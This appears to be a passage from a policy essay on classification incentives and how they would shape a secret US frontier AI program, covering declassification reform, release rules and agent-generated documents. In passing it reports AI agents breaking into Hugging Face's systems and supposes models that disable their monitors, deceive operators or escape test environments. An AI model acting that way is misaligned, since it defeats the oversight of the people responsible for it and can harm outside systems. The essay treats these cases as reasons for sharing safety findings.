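Harper's last proposal would let the Archivist of the United States and the National Declassification Center declassify other agencies' old records in the Archives' custody, and would double the Archives' budget. Archives staff could then release the radar memo without waiting for the CIA and the Air Force, and they have no weapons program or intelligence operation of their own to protect.

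They would also know less about which information was dangerous to release, and might repeat the mistaken releases of the 1990s. The Archives could reduce this risk by giving agencies a fixed period to object and requiring them to explain what harm release would cause, as the Review Board did.

Inboden (2020), in *The Classification Crisis, from Tooth to Tail*, suggested a similar default for documents that State Department historians choose for their official history of US foreign policy. These documents would become public after three years unless the agency that produced them acted to keep them secret and notified Congress. Withholding a record would then take some work, whereas an agency can now keep one secret by not answering.

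Inboden, a member of the CIA's historical review panel, also wanted ISCAP's decisions to bind agencies in later cases. The Review Board's precedents worked similarly for the Kennedy files, although agencies followed them more readily because the board could overrule the agencies.

Who runs the Archives would also matter more if they had more power. Trump dismissed the Archivist, Colleen Shogan, in February 2025. A president who could replace the Archivist at will could use the new powers to choose which secrets came out. Congress could limit this by protecting the Archivist from dismissal without cause, as it protected the members of the Review Board, and by requiring the same test for every record.

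## How the same incentives would act on a classified frontier AI program

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, but by late 2026 the US government had classified some of its own work on them, mainly its tests of how well they can attack computers.

### What the government keeps secret

In *Executive Order 14409*, issued on June 2, 2026, Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Companies can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using these provisions to require licenses for new models.

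The White House finished the details by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework for companies was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. The group Protect Democracy requested the policy under the Freedom of Information Act and sued, and the government gave it 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

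Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader directive on AI in military and intelligence work. He promised a classified annex within 90 days. He also told agencies to plan AI computing facilities with high security requirements and to write methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels". The Energy Department is to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its program for applying AI to scientific research. Agencies may develop their own AI when commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons.

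The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office, also tests models before companies release them. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

None of these documents creates a secret program to build frontier models, but the idea has official supporters. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and a program on that model would probably be classified. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may also affect what happens. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026. According to Eastern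 Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play.

The public documents do not name the officials who would hold original classification authority over such a program. They would likely be officials at the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and Clayton's office, because Trump gave those agencies most of the work. Only government officials can hold this authority, but an AI company's employees with clearances could mark documents derivatively, as defense contractors already do.

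Everything below about how a secret program would behave is an inference from the record of other classified work.

### Legal limits on classifying AI research

If a company uses its own money to find a better way to train models, officials can't simply classify the discovery, because Obama's order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. But if the NSA tests the company's model, the results belong to the government and the NSA can classify them. Hickok (2026) pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a company may learn its model's score while the model's own developers don't if they lack clearances.

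A contract can change what officials are able to classify. If the Pentagon pays the same company to train a model, the company is producing information for the government, and the program's classification guide can cover all of it.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This protection is limited because officials decide what is clearly related. A general method for making models better at mathematics is basic research, but it may also make them better at breaking codes.

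Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as covering weapon designs that private people develop on their own. If a company's model produced a workable bomb design, the company could possess a government secret without having sought one.

The limits may explain how the NSA responded in the autumn of 2026 after AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA. None of the three had confirmed this. If the report is right, the NSA made a request, as one would expect if the companies owned the discoveries.

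Companies may find such a request hard to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An arrangement like the one the NSA reportedly wanted could therefore keep private research secret without anyone classifying it.

### Five kinds of secrets

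The case for secrecy differs greatly among the things a frontier AI program would hold. The durations below are rough guesses.

| Material | Case for secrecy | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) | Very strong for the most capable models | Until equally capable models are freely available, perhaps a year or two |
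| Training methods | Strong if rivals lack them | Often months |
| Capability results | Strong for test questions and working attacks, weaker for general conclusions | As long as the tests are in use or the attacks still work |
| Safety findings | Weak for the fault and its remedy, strong for instructions that trigger dangerous behavior | Until developers have fixed the fault |
| Incident reports | Strong for weaknesses that nobody has repaired, weak for the general causes | Weeks or months |

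Model weights are easier to steal than most military technology, because a spy who copies them can run the model at once with enough computing power, without the construction work that stolen radar plans would require. Keeping weights secret also does little harm to other developers, who can learn from a description of the model instead.

The case for classifying capability results is harder to judge. The best reason to classify the government's tests, given by Hickok, is that an adversary who saw them could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A company could also train its model on the published questions and get a misleading score. But neither reason applies to a one-page summary stating that a model can break into a typical hospital's network without help. The people who defend hospitals need that summary, and Hickok notes that many security professionals at companies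 running critical infrastructure would not get it if it were classified.

Safety findings differ most from the radar memo because people outside the program may need them. The Navy can repair a radar that fails in the rain without telling anyone outside the program. But if a common training method makes AI models deceive their operators, models at half a dozen companies may have the same fault, and those companies can't fix it until they know about it.

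The Super Intelligence Force is to review how agencies learn of AI breaches, hacks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The review could bring the government many more incident reports. Separate release rules would determine whether other developers saw them.

### A safety report that other developers need

Suppose researchers in a classified program discover that a widely used training method leads models to switch off the software that monitors them. They also find an easy way to prevent it. They write a report, and an official has to decide whether to release it.

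The report would be worth $10 million to other developers and their customers (*V*). There is a 1 percent chance (*q*) that an adversary would use it to do $200 million of damage (*D*), for example by training the same behavior into a model on purpose. The expected damage is

*qD* = 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million

so release would gain society $8 million on average. The official faces a 5 percent chance of blame (*b*) that would cost $500,000 in lost career prospects (*B*), an expected $25,000. With no reward for release and no cost for withholding, the official comes out ahead by keeping the report secret, even if reviewing it takes no effort.

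With these invented figures, releasing the report is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 5 percent ($10 million ÷ $200 million). A careful official would try to find out whether it is, but the official in the example has no reason to, because withholding is personally safer either way.

Releasing a shortened report may be best. If the chance of damage were 6 percent, the expected damage would be $12 million and the official should withhold the full text. If cutting the exact training recipe lowered the report's value to $7 million and the chance of damage to 0.5 percent, the expected damage would be $1 million, and releasing the shorter version would gain $6 million. But someone has to make the cuts and could be blamed for missing a sentence that should have come out.

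Delay also does much more harm here than it does to a historian, because the report loses its value if other developers discover the fault themselves or change their methods. If both its value and the possible damage halve every four months, releasing it after a year would gain society only $1 million instead of $8 million. After ten years, the default period under Obama's order, the report would be worth about one cent and would help only historians.

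### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

Private companies have sometimes released this kind of report quickly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI published a report on the incident about six weeks later, on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risks, published reports the same day. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same problems, and readers could compare OpenAI's account with the outside accounts.

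In a classified program, METR and Redwood would have needed staff with the right clearances before they could start. Their reports would have carried the classification markings of the documents they drew on. Most engineers at other companies could not have read the reports, and even cleared engineers would have had to show they needed the information for their work.

The incident doesn't prove that companies are naturally open, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet after that. Companies also have reasons to hide failures from customers, regulators and people who might sue them. A classified program might report a failure to its superiors more reliably than a company reports one to the public, but a superior in the Pentagon can't fix another company's model.

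### Thirty thousand agents marking documents

AI could also increase the number of classified documents. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 30,000 agents were working on one of its internal platforms. If a classified program had that many, and each wrote ten marked documents a day, they would produce

30,000 × 10 × 365 = 109.5 million

classified documents a year, more than twice the government's 49 million derivative decisions in fiscal year 2017.

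The figure of ten documents a day is an assumption, and the comparison has the same weakness as ISOO's old totals. Many of the agents' documents would be logs or short messages that repeat information already classified, and people might never read them. If the program counted only finished reports, the number could be a hundred times smaller.

Even so, the calculation shows why ordinary oversight would fail. Meeting ISOO's target of reading about one percent would require reading more than a million documents a year, but its inspectors read 161 in fiscal year 2024.

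Because derivative documents take the latest date among their sources, agents would also spread long classification periods faster than people do. Suppose that 2 percent of the program's documents carry a 25-year date and the rest expire sooner. An analyst who draws on five documents chosen at random has about a 10 percent chance of picking up the 25-year date. An agent that draws on 50 has a chance of

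1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

Other agents would then use the new document as a source. After a few rounds, nearly everything in the program would be classified for 25 years, even though officials had chosen that period for only one document in fifty.

Someone also has to be accountable for the markings. Obama's order requires each derivative classifier to be identifiable by name or a personal identifier and to receive regular training. If 1,000 employees supervised the 30,000 agents, each would be responsible for 300 documents a day. Few would read more than a handful, so most would let the agents mark everything at the highest level the guide allowed.

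But AI agents do not get tired and have no careers to protect. A program could instruct them to keep secrets in separate paragraphs, record the source of each one, and write an unclassified version of every report. People skip these tasks because they are tedious. The agents would still follow the program's classification guide, so if the guide were bad, they would apply it 109.5 million times a year.

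### Why AI secrets might not last

The comparison with older secrets may fail because rivals would soon make the same discoveries. A secret training method could become common knowledge in months, unlike the location of a missile silo. One possible sign of this is a joint government statement, reported by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, that more than one AI company had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption. The companies may have found different things, but they were evidently making progress on similar problems at about the same time.

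If outside researchers rediscovered something the program had classified, keeping it secret would be pointless, but it would stay classified until an official declassified it, and officials are usually not rewarded for doing that. Until then, a cleared researcher could not confirm that a method in a public paper was the one the program used. Fast progress in AI could therefore increase overclassification, because secrets would stop being useful sooner and more of the program's information would be classified for no reason.

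Companies also want to sell their products, and scientists want credit for discoveries. The Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that Anthropic published theoretical work on cryptography the same week the government announced the undisclosed discoveries. Government policy also favors commercial products. In his June memo, Trump told agencies to bring in the newest models from several suppliers and to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can. As long as the best models are on sale, there is little to keep secret about their general abilities. The comparison with weapons programs is weakest here, but it would become much stronger if the government started building the best models itself.

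Commercial interest can also favor secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the unpublished testing framework helps large companies, which saw it in advance, while open-source developers were mostly left out. A company that knows the government's rules can plan its releases around them, and it gains little if smaller rivals learn them too. Once it depends on classified contracts, it may have even less reason to object to the secrecy.

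Finally, software could speed up review, as it has with the State Department's cables. An AI program would have better software, more people who know how to use it, and mostly electronic records, though none of that would remove the fear of blame.

### Why they might last anyway

Officials would write a new program's first classification guide when they knew least about which facts were dangerous. They could list specific methods and results and risk leaving one out, or they could simply write "all capability results." Any criticism of the broad version would come much later, if at all, after thousands of documents had been classified under it.

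Fear of blame would also be greater than in most fields. An official who released a report on an AI model's knowledge of biology might worry about helping terrorists kill thousands of people, whereas a report on a military radar might help one enemy against one kind of ship. The official would also have no reliable way to show that the risk was small.

The staff would have their own reasons for caution. Researchers who lost their clearances would lose access to their work, and probably their jobs. Former employees would have to submit writing about the program for review before publishing it. AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, so the threat of losing a job is weaker for them than for career intelligence officers. But someone who has spent five years on secret work may have no work they can show a new employer.

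Outside checks might not cover a classified program. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, promising safety controls and an independent external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. An auditor without a clearance could not check how a model was used in classified work, so a company could keep every promise in the agreement while its auditor knew nothing about its classified contracts.

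CAISI's recent history gives some direct evidence of how security officials treat AI findings. The center used to publish its assessments of AI models. In June 2026, administration officials told it to stop while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cited unnamed sources. Agencies finished the framework at the start of August, but on November 8, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the center, by then renamed, as still not publishing its research, three months after members of Congress started asking why.

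The temporary halt outlasted its stated reason, as temporary secrets often do. But the news reports don't mention anyone classifying the assessments, and fear of blame is only one possible explanation. Some officials thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted more control over testing. The center had also lost staff and had no permanent leader, so it may have had less to publish. Agencies have long competed for control of information, and that could explain the episode at least as well as worries about national security.

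### When releasing too much would be worse

Releasing some AI secrets could do so much damage that officials would be right to withhold them even if the chance of harm were very low. Suppose a report would be worth $10 million to other developers but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million, ten times the report's value. Release would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 1 in 100,000, and no official can tell such small probabilities apart.

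A mistaken release is also permanent, because the government can't take back a file once people have copied it around the world. The government can still publish a withheld report later, so when nobody understands a new capability, the safest policy may be to keep it secret for a while and study it.

The encryption discoveries show how this can work. If the companies had published everything at once, attackers might have used the weaknesses before banks and hospitals could change their systems. The government instead told people what to do without explaining what the companies had found. The NSA urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption and published a list of older methods to remove. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that a discovery was new and valid,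 according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

This partial secrecy caused harm. US officials said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but outsiders could not check that claim, and it was unclear how to reconcile it with the call for immediate action. Rumors spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and Faisal reports that the week's warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets. Publishing a working attack would probably have caused more harm.

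Secrecy can also lead to disaster, which an official who considers only the worst result of release will miss. If a fault could make a widely used model dangerous, hiding it from the model's developers might cost far more than $10 million. The argument for caution is therefore strongest for weights, working attacks and weapons knowledge, where outsiders mostly need to know only that a danger exists, and weaker for a safety finding that other developers could act on.

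### Choices to make at the start

Secrecy would be easiest to limit before anyone wrote the program's first classification guide, because no official would yet have to take the risk of removing a line from it.

Officials need not use the ten-year default for declassification. The guide could keep training methods classified for one year and test questions until the program stopped using them. A capability result might be declassified when a company publicly released an equally capable model. An official could keep a particular item classified for longer, but would have to write down why it still needed protection, so withholding it would take some effort.

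Short declassification dates would be useless if agents kept copying the longest date from their sources. The program would need software that tracked a separate date for each paragraph and released the harmless paragraphs when their dates arrived. Model weights and weapons knowledge would need to stay classified longer, and officials might be tempted to describe ordinary methods as weapons knowledge to get the extra time. Even a one-year date would be too late for an urgent safety report.

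The program's classification guide could set a separate rule for safety findings. The description of a fault and its remedy would stay unclassified unless an official showed what specific harm releasing them would cause. Officials could still classify the instructions that trigger the fault. Researchers would have to write a version of each finding for other developers within, say, 30 days.

The rule would also protect officials who followed it from blame. If it cut the chance of blame in the earlier example from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected cost of blame would fall from $25,000 to $2,500. If justifying secrecy took $10,000 worth of work, the official would then do better to release the report as long as preparing it for release cost less than $7,500. Withholding a report on a working biological weapon would be much easier to justify, so the rule would encourage release less in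 the cases where secrecy matters most.

The rule's main weakness is that safety findings and capability results overlap. A report that a model escaped from its test environment describes both a fault and an impressive skill at hacking. An official who wanted to keep the report secret would call it a capability result. Someone other than the program's managers would need to settle such disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's outputs purely on "institutional faith". If the program enforced the rule on itself, people would have to accept its decisions on that kind of faith.

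Lin's plan to charge offices for each classified word would need changes to work with AI agents. At his price of $3.60 per Secret word, 109.5 million documents with 200 Secret words each would cost about $79 billion a year, nearly all of it for repeated information. A program could instead charge its offices for each new item in the classification guide and for every year they kept it there. The charge would then apply to decisions people make, and a manager might hesitate to renew a secret that rivals had already rediscovered.

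Like Lin's prices, such a charge would not reflect danger or public benefit, and a well-funded program might just pay it. It would be the riskiest of these changes to rely on alone, because one secret left unprotected could do far more damage in AI than in most fields.

A small outside board of cleared experts, with the power to overrule the program, could decide disputes over what to release. The obvious model is the Review Board that handled the Kennedy files. An AI board could use precedents even more effectively, because AI agents would produce thousands of documents that raised the same question. But the Kennedy board had years to review old records, while an AI board would have to decide within weeks. Its members would also need to understand current models well enough to challenge the people who built them.

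It would also need protection from the officials it overruled. CAISI has many of the right skills, but its budget is $10 million a year, and in April the White House removed a new director within days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change said closer ties to the president might bring the center more attention and money, but those ties would not help it publish a finding that embarrassed the White House.

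Officials could put the expiry dates and the safety rule into the first guide without waiting for Congress, but they could also remove them later. A board with its own legal powers, whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, would need a statute. Congress would find it easier to pass one before the program had built up secrets, and contractors and agencies that would defend it.
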